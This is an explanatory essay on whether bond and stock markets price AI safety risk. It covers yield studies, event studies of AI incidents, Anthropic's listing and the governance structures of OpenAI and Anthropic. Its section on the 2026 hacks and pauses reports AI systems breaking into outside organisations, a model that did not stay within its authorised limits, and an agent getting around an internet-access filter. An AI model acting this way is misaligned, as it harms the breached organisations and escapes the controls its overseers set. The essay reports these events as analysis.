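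The July 2026 version of their work covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. To test whether chance could explain the falls, Andrews and Farboodi measured yields around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they found that a result as extreme as theirs would occur about 4% of the time if releases had no effect, using the three weeks on either side of a release. With six weeks on either side, the figure was 13%, above the usual 5% threshold for ruling out chance. A second method, which shifts the yields in time and leaves the release dates alone, gave weaker results (8% and 15%).

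Forecasters on Metaculus brought forward their median date for general AI around the time of 17 of the releases and pushed it back around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the forecast date moved earlier. The random dates matched that fall less than 1% of the time over the shorter period and 4% of the time over the longer one.

This is decent evidence that AI news moves the bond market, but 30 dates is a small sample, and 16 of them are in 2025, a year with plenty of other economic news. The result holds when any one release is removed. When some combinations of two or three are removed, the fall remains but is no longer statistically significant.

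The fall in yields is surprising because, according to the Ramsey rule, faster AI progress should raise them, whether investors expect riches or extinction. Taken at face value, the falls mean that a typical release led investors to expect less growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the falls, the average release would have to lower expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 points.

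Those numbers are hard to believe when added up. Thirty releases at nearly 0.1 points each would have cut the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 2.9 points. Investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, or nearly 60% over thirty years, and real yields in 2022 would then have been much higher than they were. Expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points, which is most of the growth people in rich countries normally expect. Investors may have changed their minds back between releases, but the simple reading holds only if they did so repeatedly.

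Andrews and Farboodi test more directly whether extinction explains the falls. They compare ordinary US government bonds with inflation-linked ones that pay on the same date. Extinction would wipe out both payments, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect the ratio of the two prices. For bonds of about nine years and longer, the ratio did change around releases, though the evidence is again only moderately strong. Something other than fear of extinction must have moved at least part of the market, possibly lower expected inflation.

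### Why good news might lower yields

Several economists think investors can expect more growth from AI and still accept lower yields. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig and his co-authors, Kung and Paron, doubt that falling yields mean lower growth expectations. They suggest AI could improve the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer and more valuable. Andrews and Farboodi's other results fit this explanation only partly. The cost of insuring against a US government default showed no clear pattern around releases, and yields on corporate bonds fell along with those on government bonds.

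A second possibility is that AI makes the people who buy safe bonds more anxious. In Caleb Maresca's earlier model, households racing for AI workers pushed interest rates up to between 10% and 16%, but in his newer one rates fall. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth in the newer model from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate drops to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that rates can fall because AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while everyone else expects to consume less and wants safe savings. Maresca finds that today's long-term yields would fall only slightly, so a real yield of 2% or 2.5% is not evidence for or against his model.

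The bond manager PIMCO similarly expects AI to increase demand for safe assets for some years, even if it raises growth in the long run. PIMCO makes its money managing bonds, so its clients would presumably like this to be true.

Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* that the large technology companies' spending on AI, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected growth with great uncertainty. If they are right, yields are falling even though investors expect high growth, and the bond market is a poor gauge of investors' optimism or fear. Economists can interpret the same fall in yields as a sign that investors expect stagnation or a boom, depending on whose savings they think set bond prices.

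We can't tell from share prices whether markets price loss of control or extinction. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, and if investors have logarithmic utility, the two effects cancel out. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved consistently around AI model releases.

### AI shares as insurance

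AI share prices can be high even if investors are worried about AI. Someone who fears that AI will take her job has a reason to buy the shares, because they would pay most when she needed the money. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models this motive and examines how extinction risk affects it.

In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total output by half but cuts the typical household's consumption by a quarter, because most of the gains go to people who own private stakes in AI. Households can't buy those stakes, so they buy listed AI shares instead. After the leap, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to them, and dividends on AI shares more than triple, while those on other shares rise by a fifth. Households are therefore willing to pay extra for AI shares in advance.

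Extinction makes this insurance less valuable, because it leaves nobody to collect. The next table assumes a 1% chance of the leap each year.

| Chance that the leap causes extinction | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares, in years of dividends | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 24.8 | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

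In principle, fear of extinction narrows the price gap between AI shares and other shares, but in practice the effect would be almost impossible to detect. If the leap had a 0.8% chance of happening each year and carried no risk of extinction, AI shares would cost 21.2 years of dividends and other shares 12.3, nearly the same as in the table's last row. An investor who saw these prices couldn't tell whether people had become more afraid of extinction or had decided that the leap was less likely. The narrower gap also wouldn't put a dangerous AI company at a disadvantage to a safer one, because the model treats all AI shares alike.

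The paper should be read with some caution. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and most of one appendix, and a group of AI agents wrote nearly all the rest from his outline. He chose the best of five drafts and corrected a handful of errors by hand. The third proposition concerns households that would block AI development because they can't insure against it. In the preface he warns that it is incorrect as written, although it would hold if the model left out extinction. The result on extinction and share prices is separate and has a short proof, and the figures for non-AI shares match the paper's formula. But the model illustrates a motive without measuring it, and nobody knows how much of the price of AI shares comes from people who want insurance and how much from people who just expect high profits.

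### Disasters that investors would survive

Most ways to lose control of an AI system would leave people alive, and investors treat these dangers very differently from extinction. After a severe but survivable disaster, money matters more and a safe bond still pays. If a disaster would halve everyone's consumption and people have a risk aversion of 2, a dollar would matter four times as much after the disaster as it does today. A 10% chance of the disaster would then raise the price of a $100 bond to $90 + $40 = $130, while a 10% chance of extinction would lower it to $90.

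The two fears can therefore cancel out. If investors see a 9% chance of extinction and a 3% chance of the survivable disaster, the bond is worth $88 + $12 = $100, the same as if they feared nothing. For this reason, Chow and colleagues treat the two dangers separately. Normal bond prices are weak evidence that investors are calm, since some may be buying bonds out of fear.

Survivable dangers also let investors tell one company from another. Take two AI developers whose shares will each pay $100 if all goes well, and give the first a 2% chance of an accident that makes its own shares worthless:

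| What the first developer's accident does | First developer's share | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ruins only that developer | $98 | $100 |
| Also halves everyone's consumption | $98 | $106 |
| Kills everyone | $98 | $98 |

In the middle row, the rival's share costs more than $100 because it still pays out in a disaster, when money is scarce. Investors who understand the risk would pay more for the careful company in the first two rows. The gap is wider in the middle row, where the accident is worse, but disappears in the last row, where the accident is worst.

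Even in the first two rows, the first developer's share falls by only $2, because the price reflects what its shareholders would lose, not the harm an accident would do to everyone else. Investors also have to know which developer is dangerous, and they may have little evidence of that before an accident. They know much more afterwards, and they have survived every AI accident so far and been able to trade on what they learned.

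## Have safety failures cost investors money?

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi that belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi braked but hit her too. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. Fourteen months later GM stopped funding robotaxis, after putting more than $10bn into Cruise.

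### How Cruise lost its value

Investors had valued Cruise at $30bn in 2021. Three weeks after the accident, California's motor vehicle regulator suspended its permits for driverless cars and said that Cruise had misrepresented how safe the cars were. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that its staff had tried to play officials the full video over a bad internet connection, but had not told them about the dragging. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. An outside valuation put its shares at just under $12 for the last quarter of 2023, down from just over $24 the quarter before. When GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, Microsoft, which had bought a stake in Cruise in 2021, wrote off about $800m.

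The fines came to about $2.1m, and the woman reportedly received a settlement of between $8m and $12m. If the accident caused only a tenth of GM's $10bn loss, it cost the owners at least seventy times as much as the fines and settlement combined, so they had a strong financial reason to prevent it.

It is uncertain how much of the loss the accident caused. GM blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding the service. Cruise had already lost about $1.9bn in the first nine months of 2023, so GM might have given up on it anyway. But investors were still willing to back robotaxis. Waymo, a rival owned by Alphabet, kept its permits and raised $5.6bn in October 2024. Cruise probably failed because regulators stopped trusting it while a competitor with a better record was ready to take its place.

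A robotaxi company needs a permit to earn anything in California, so the regulator could punish Cruise quickly. Developers of chatbots and AI agents need no such permit to sell their products in the United States. The government's response to a reported weakness did lead Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, but that was unusual.

### Share prices after AI accidents

Most AI failures are much smaller than this one, and economists look for their cost with event studies. They first estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market. If the shares tend to move by 1.2% for every 1% the market moves, and the market falls by 2% on the day of an accident, the shares should fall by 2.4%. If they fall by 3.4% instead, economists call the extra percentage point the abnormal return and attribute it to the accident. They usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case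 the news leaks early or spreads slowly.

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they lowered the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures cost more than older ones. Inaccuracy caused the largest losses, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness, in that order. This ranking fits the hopeful view of investors fairly well, since customers notice inaccuracy first, but it also suggests that investors react less strongly to failures that mainly hurt other people.

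*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger figure, an average abnormal return of −21.04% at five US banks and financial companies. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. The five-company average is a poor guide to what a typical AI failure costs, because one collapse can produce it. If four companies lost 2% and the fifth lost 97%, the average loss would be 21%.

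Hacks have a longer record than AI failures. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues studied cyber incidents that made the news between 2012 and 2022. The companies involved lost 0.89% of their value on average, or $277bn in total, but the researchers could not distinguish the average loss from zero after they corrected for two problems with the usual significance test. That test treats each incident as separate evidence, although hacked companies resemble each other and their shares tend to move together. It also ignores that shares move more than usual around big news. Without these corrections, the loss would be highly significant.

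Some kinds of hack still led to larger losses. Companies that lost data fell in value by 1.3% on average, or about $1.9bn each, and health companies fell by 5.2%. Ransomware attacks had no clear effect. Maréchal and colleagues also cite a study that found a 3.5% loss over the year after a data breach. In that year, banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales. A study that covers only a few days would miss most of that.

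These companies were mostly the victims of hacks. In the summer of 2026, the AI developers' own systems did the hacking. Investors might worry more about this because the fault is in the product, or less if the stolen data belonged to someone else.

Changes in rivals' share prices also make the loss harder to measure, as Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains. Suppose an accident at one AI developer lowers its shares by 5% and its rivals' shares by 4%, because investors expect new rules for all of them. A study that compares the developer with an index of AI companies will find a loss of about 1%. If the rivals gain customers and their shares rise instead, the same method will exaggerate the loss. Both effects seem likely in an industry with so few leading companies.

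Even a large fall in a company's market value after an AI failure may have little to do with safety. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) mentions that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than $100bn of market value amid criticism of its technical readiness in AI. This seems to refer to February 2023, when an advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard, contained a factual mistake. The mistake hurt nobody, but investors feared that Google had fallen behind OpenAI.

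### What companies think investors should know

US-listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so their filings show which AI failures they and their lawyers expect to cost money. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents since 2016 to the filings of the companies involved. They used AI models to sort both into 24 types of risk, and checked samples by hand.

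The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk, before or soon after the incident, for 67% of system failures, which include errors, unreliable performance and security weaknesses. They had done so for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or concentrated power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet disclosed in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet didn't disclose that type of risk.

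Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them, so a company may have left out a risk that cost it a lot. A company's size also affects what it discloses. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because a single accident makes so little difference to a company that large. Still, the gap between 67% and 2% is about what one would expect if harm to outsiders rarely costs shareholders money.

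Disclosure has improved. Companies' disclosures failed to cover 61% of system failures between 2016 and 2019, but only 19% between 2024 and 2026. But companies seldom say much about what went wrong. Only 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its warnings to mention the incident, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of them.

### The hacks and pauses of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected an intruder in its systems. About a week later OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. The AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training for two weeks.

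OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, but Sam Altman postponed it after the attack, probably until 2027, WGCU reports. In November, California sued the company over the attack. The postponement may have cost more than the lawsuit so far, because early investors and staff must wait longer to sell their shares and nobody knows what price the shares will fetch next year.

There is no sign that customers left OpenAI in large numbers. By October it was telling investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50bn and would rise to $70bn by the end of the year, and it was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25tn, according to The Paypers. Its previous round, in March, had valued it at $852bn. A company that wants to raise money has reason to sound confident, and the new round had not been completed. But if the attack reduced what investors would pay, growth seems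 to have more than made up for it.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations. It found the breaches by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU. Anthropic's revenue grew by about $6.9bn in the second quarter, to $11.6bn. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96bn, a somewhat smaller increase of $5.4bn. The breaches may have put off some customers, but better models from rivals could also explain the smaller increase.

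Customers who disliked the hacks also had few alternatives. In August Meta said its Muse model had hacked another company during a security test, and in September Google admitted that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Buyers can punish a careless company only if a more careful one does the same job, as Waymo did for Cruise's passengers. When all the leading developers have the same problem within a few months, each loses less business.

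OpenAI gave up sales on 28 September, when it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. In tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI had also just paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent got around a filter on its internet access. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of what the halt cost. An agent that exceeds its instructions might have harmed customers and damaged the company's reputation, so the halt could also have been good business.

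Politics may have cost investors more than any of these incidents. In early October, when prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares already knew about the summer's hacks, they valued the company at up to $2tn. They lowered this to between $1.4tn and $1.5tn after the company briefed them on its finances. Then the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, fell by 6.4% on 5 November, and the valuation under discussion fell to between $1.2tn and $1.3tn, The Paypers reports. WGCU reports that technology shares fell after the midterm elections because investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry.

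If the fear of new laws explained the whole of that last change, it would have cost Anthropic's owners about $200bn in expected value. That is an upper limit at best, because voters were also angry about data centres and investors were already worried about an AI bubble. But the estimate suggests that a safety failure may cost shareholders most through a new government, with losses coming months later and at every AI company at once. An event study of the days after each hack would not capture any of those losses.

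### A delay that didn't hurt the share price

When Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November, it also said it had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its shares were up about 7% early in the day and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. The rise added almost $200bn to the company's market value.

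A six-week delay is unlikely to have made Anthropic $200bn more valuable. Some index funds had to buy the shares, and an analyst had estimated that the company's annualised revenue would approach $89bn by December, up from $81bn at the end of October, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. AI shares in general were also recovering. MarketBeat's automated alerts classed the delay as neutral news in the morning and negative news later that day.

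Even if investors disliked the delay and priced it correctly, the effect would probably be too small to notice in Anthropic's share price, which moves by several per cent on an ordinary day. If the new model would add $30bn a year to revenue, a six-week delay would cost roughly $3.5bn in sales, or 0.3% of a market value of $1.3tn, before counting the running costs it saves.

The main danger of a delay for investors is that a rival overtakes the company. Dario Amodei called this delay substantial because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If investors had expected Anthropic to lose its place, the shares should have fallen a long way regardless of other news. The rise is therefore decent evidence that they didn't expect the delay to do serious damage, but weak evidence that they valued the extra safety.

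### What Anthropic told its buyers

Anthropic's listing is the closest thing to a direct test, because US law required the company to describe its risks to potential investors. Anthropic warned that AI could be misused or act in unintended ways, citing the recent hacks as an example, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It said that failing to manage these risks could damage its brand and financial results, NDTV Profit reports. It also warned that AI that helps build its successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News.

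Anthropic also called its safety programmes "resource-intensive", Axadle Times reports. It told prospective investors that returns on its safety research are uncertain and that competition pushes it to keep releasing more capable models, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to Humanity'*. Its draft prospectus devoted about twice as many pages to risks as that of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

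Demand for the shares was still strong enough for Anthropic to price them above its planned range of $70 to $78. Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 each for 980 million shares, including those its founders sold. That price valued the company at about $1.5tn, up from $965bn in May. New money accounts for about $105bn of the increase.

| Date | Share price | Compared with the $83 offer |
|---|---|---|
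| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | 34% higher |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | 17% higher |
| Three trading days later | About $78 | 6% lower |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | 11% higher |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | 28% higher |
| 4 December, during trading | $126.00 | 52% higher |

Within about two weeks, Anthropic's shares lost a fifth of their value and then gained more than 60%. The finanzen.at article *Anthropic Stock Is Now Trading as ANT* (2026) reports the fall below the offer price, and MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* gives the last price.

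Buyers may have read the warnings, cared about them, and still thought the shares were cheap. If a buyer believes that a share would be worth $100 without any danger of a ruinous accident, and sees a 15% chance of one, she should pay up to $85. Another buyer who sees no danger but expects slower growth might also pay $85. We can't tell from the price which of them bought the share.

Forecasts of Anthropic's growth differ so much that considerable fear about safety could go unnoticed in its share price. In late November and early December, analysts' price targets ranged from $90 at HSBC to $300 at Arete Research. Across all the company's shares, that gap is worth about $2.8tn, more than twice Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that, apart from the threat to humanity, the more immediate question was what misbehaving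 models would mean for the company's ability to grow. An investor who thinks this way treats the risk as only one of many things that affect future sales.

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main US share indexes fell to their lowest level in seven months on the day of Anthropic's debut because of worries about AI. That fall makes Anthropic's gain more impressive, but the same worries had already lowered its offer price.

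Scarcity probably also supported the share price. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to list on its own, and it sold only about 7% of its shares in the offering. Altimeter Capital, an early investor, asked for $5bn of them, the largest request in its 20-year history, according to WGCU. When so few shares are available, the keenest buyers set the price. Thousands of fund managers may have decided not to buy after reading the same warnings, but they hardly affected the price because they had no shares to sell. More shares should become available around 15 December, when some existing holders can sell.

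The comparison also leaves out OpenAI, which had the most serious incident of the summer and then didn't list, so its shares had no public market price after the attack. A sample that includes only companies confident enough to list will understate what safety failures cost investors.

Long risk warnings might even reduce investors' reaction to the next accident. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and others which found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have already taken the risk into account, as disclosure rules intend, or they may have grown used to warnings that every AI company now prints. The first explanation would be reassuring, but a smaller reaction fits both.

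### What companies spend on safety

Companies publish very little about how much they spend on safety, though they would have a reason to tell investors if investors rewarded it. Axadle Times points out that Anthropic's prospectus didn't state how much the company spends on safety research. The best figure available is still the 6% of Anthropic's research computing that went to safety work in a sample week in July.

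This share covers only research computing, not the computing that serves customers, and one week may not be typical. Anthropic spent $7.33bn on computing in 2025. If half of that went to research and 6% of the research computing was for safety, safety computing would have cost about $220m, or 5% of that year's revenue. Salaries would add a good deal more.

In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new safety team over the next four years. The team was meant to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded it less than a year later, and Fortune reported that it had never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI's investors don't seem to have objected. The company raised $6.6bn in October 2024 at a valuation of $157bn, almost twice what it had been worth at the start of the year.

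Budgets are also hard to compare because companies can choose what to count as safety work. The 18,000 security fixes make it harder for a criminal to steal a dangerous model, but they also protect Anthropic's trade secrets, so even a company with no interest in safety would want many of them. One company counts training a model to follow instructions as safety work, while another counts it as product development.

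Shareholders should be willing to fund much more safety research than these figures suggest. At a market value of $1.3tn, an extra $1bn of research is worth its cost to Anthropic's shareholders if it lowers the chance of losing the whole company by 0.08 percentage points. Anyone who takes the warnings in the prospectus seriously should find it plausible that the research would be worth the money. Shareholders may doubt that more funding would reduce the risk that much, or skilled researchers may be too scarce for more funding to improve safety quickly. Shareholders may also know too little about the present budget to ask for a bigger one.

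### What would settle the question

If the market rewards safety, share prices should respond when investors learn that one developer is more careful than another, even if both are growing equally fast. The best test would compare the share prices of two listed companies with similar models after an independent evaluator published a surprising safety result about one of them, on a day with no other important news. If the prices diverged only when a release date or sales forecast changed, the market would be rewarding growth rather than safety.

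One such day would prove little. Suppose the gap between the two companies' shares normally changes by about 4% a day, and a bad safety result lowers one company's shares by a further 1%. A study would need about 125 separate results to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance threshold. KTVU's list of the main AI safety incidents and delays between July and September has six entries, and several concern companies that weren't publicly traded or for which AI models are a small part of the business.

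Researchers would also need to know when investors learned of each failure. Google's hacks happened in May, but the company disclosed them only in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, and some traders may have heard rumours in between. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, proposes a dedicated entry for AI incidents on Form 8-K, which US-listed companies use to report important events soon after they happen. This would give every incident a date. It would also include failures that newspapers don't find interesting enough to report, which are probably the most useful for learning whether investors respond to the failure or to the headlines.

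Customer contracts could provide more evidence than share prices do. If business customers value safety, they should renew less often after a breach, or demand a discount, even when the developer's models still perform best. Loan rates could provide similar evidence if lenders charge a careless developer more interest than a careful one with the same cash and sales. The companies and banks already have most of this information, but they don't have to publish it.

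If OpenAI goes public in 2027, it would have to explain the Hugging Face attack and the lawsuit that followed in its prospectus. Investors would then be able to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, two similar frontier developers with different safety records, which they could not do in November 2026.

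## Can company structure keep investors' interests in check?

A share normally gives its owner part of the profit and a vote on who runs the company. Founders who worry about investors' influence can sell shares that carry no vote, or give votes to people who own no shares. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried this so that someone who earns nothing from a dangerous model can stop its release.

### What the law allows

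The strictest tool is nonprofit control. A US charity has no owners, and its directors have to serve its stated purpose even if it sets up a business. Investors in that business can be entitled to profits by contract, but the charity chooses who runs the business. If the charity strays from its purpose, the state's attorney general can take it to court, but donors and the public usually can't.

A public benefit corporation has ordinary shareholders, but its directors have a looser duty to them. Directors of a normal Delaware company have wide discretion but can't openly put the public ahead of shareholders. In 2010, for example, a Delaware judge struck down some of the takeover defences at the classified-ads site Craigslist, whose founders had justified them partly as a way to protect its community spirit. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh shareholders' financial interests,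 the company's stated purpose and the interests of people the company affects, as Anthropic explains in its prospectus.

The law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give investors' interests. It protects directors who inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that a sensible person might make. Anthropic's board could probably delay a model by a year or release it immediately, and defend either choice in court.

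Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a private company they need 2% of the shares, which would have cost about $19bn at Anthropic's valuation in May 2026. In a listed company $2m of stock is enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. The listing therefore made such a lawsuit much easier to bring. But a hospital that loses patients because of an AI system can't use this rule unless it owns the stock, and most shareholders would lose money if they won a delay.

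A public benefit company can change its purpose. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic promised in its 2021 charter to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. That change was harmless, but since 2020 a simple majority of votes has been enough to end a Delaware company's public benefit status, unless its charter requires more. The status therefore protects directors who want to be careful, but does little to restrain directors or majority owners who don't.

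### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit but found that donations wouldn't pay for the computing power it wanted. In 2019 it created a business under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors. Anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit, as the newsletter Market Memo explains.

A cap on returns can make investors more careful. Suppose an investor has put in $1m and can choose between two plans. The careful plan returns $80m for certain, and the rushed plan has an even chance of returning $300m or nothing.

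| | Careful plan | Rushed plan, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $80m | $150m |
| Cap of 100 times the investment | $80m | $50m |

The cap removes the part of the payoff that made the gamble attractive, but it makes no difference when the possible returns are below the cap. If the careful plan returned $30m and the rushed one had an even chance of returning $90m, the investor would choose the rushed plan with or without the cap. Very few investments return 100 times the money, so this cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history.

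### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

The legal design worked as intended. TIME points out that OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase anyone's profits, under an arrangement Altman had helped create. Microsoft, the largest investor, could not vote to overrule them.

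But Microsoft could offer jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to do so. Many of them also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86bn, roughly triple its value at the start of the year. The sale was unlikely to go ahead at that price without Altman and most of the staff. The board had the legal right to hold out, but it might have been left with almost no employees.

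The evidence is mixed on whether this was a victory of profit over safety, as people often describe it. An independent review found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Some employees may have been loyal to Altman, or angry with a board that barely explained itself. Still, investors and staff clearly had a lot of power without votes, because they could take away what the company needed.

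In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, doubted that unusual company structures could contain the profit motive by themselves. Hart and Zingales's selfish bidder could not have bought the OpenAI board's votes, but the company's staff and its main supplier of computing power put the same pressure on the board.

### What OpenAI's investors gained in 2025

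In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over the business. Former employees and other critics objected, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the charity, examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. That October the business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns, which gave investors most of the rest of what they wanted. Market Memo attributes the change to investors' wish for a simpler structure and for shares they could sell.

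The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. The foundation would have received every dollar above the caps under the old rules. It now gets about 26 cents of each, although it also has the right to more shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. In the example of the two plans, the investor is back in the first row and prefers to rush.

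The attorneys general obtained some unusual conditions in return. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. These terms are stricter than public benefit law, and public officials can enforce them.

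Someone still has to decide which questions are about safety. Delaying a release to fix a security flaw is clearly a safety decision, but spending $50bn on faster chips might affect safety just as much and look like ordinary business. The foundation's board and the company's board also had almost all the same members at first.

Harvard's Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if the structure makes it hard for OpenAI to go public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. He said Sam Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

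The foundation is also an investor. Its stake was worth about $130bn in October 2025, nearly all its wealth. Take the second safety measure from the $1tn example, which costs the owners $10bn, saves them $5bn and saves other people $100bn. A foundation with 26% of the shares would bear $1.3bn of the owners' $5bn net loss, leaving it with that much less to spend on, say, medical research. Its directors should readily accept this, because the benefit to the public is so much larger. But they would have to accept a loss that shows up in the foundation's accounts for the sake of a benefit that nobody can see.

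### Microsoft and the AGI clause

OpenAI's original deal with Microsoft let Microsoft use only technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft, the largest investor, would then lose access to new systems just as they became most powerful and perhaps most dangerous.

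This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had agreed on a financial test that defined AGI as a system able to earn about $100bn in profits. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it has little to do with danger, since a system could be capable of causing a catastrophe long before it had earned $100bn, or could earn that much without being very dangerous.

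The October 2025 deal replaced most of the limit with a fixed date, letting Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. If OpenAI announced AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it, but Microsoft would keep those rights whatever the panel decided. Microsoft therefore has more to gain from very advanced AI than before, and more to lose if OpenAI loses control of it. However, the charity's directors gave up the power to declare AI too important for a commercial licence and thereby end their main investor's rights to it.

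Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, and it went ahead seven months later. Musk's company xAI competes with OpenAI and would have gained from a delay. Such conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when enforcement depends on private lawsuits, because few people other than rivals have both the money and the motive to sue an AI company for years. The attorneys general had no stake in a competitor, and by the time the restructuring went ahead they had obtained more from OpenAI than Musk had.

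### Who decides at Anthropic

During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's investors anxiously questioned its general counsel, Brian Israel, according to TIME. Anthropic had already set up its own safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the trust's lawyers describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which pays them nothing but lets them elect a number of directors that grew over time to a majority of the board. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors who could weigh profit against the public interest when a decision would have consequences far beyond the company.

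Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus added a second special share, Class F, held by a company that the seven founders own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the public's Class A shares have one vote each but together can never hold more than 49.9% of the vote on these matters.

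Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct it, but Dario Amodei can't do so alone. If no four agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. A serious quarrel among the founders would therefore hand the decision to outside investors.

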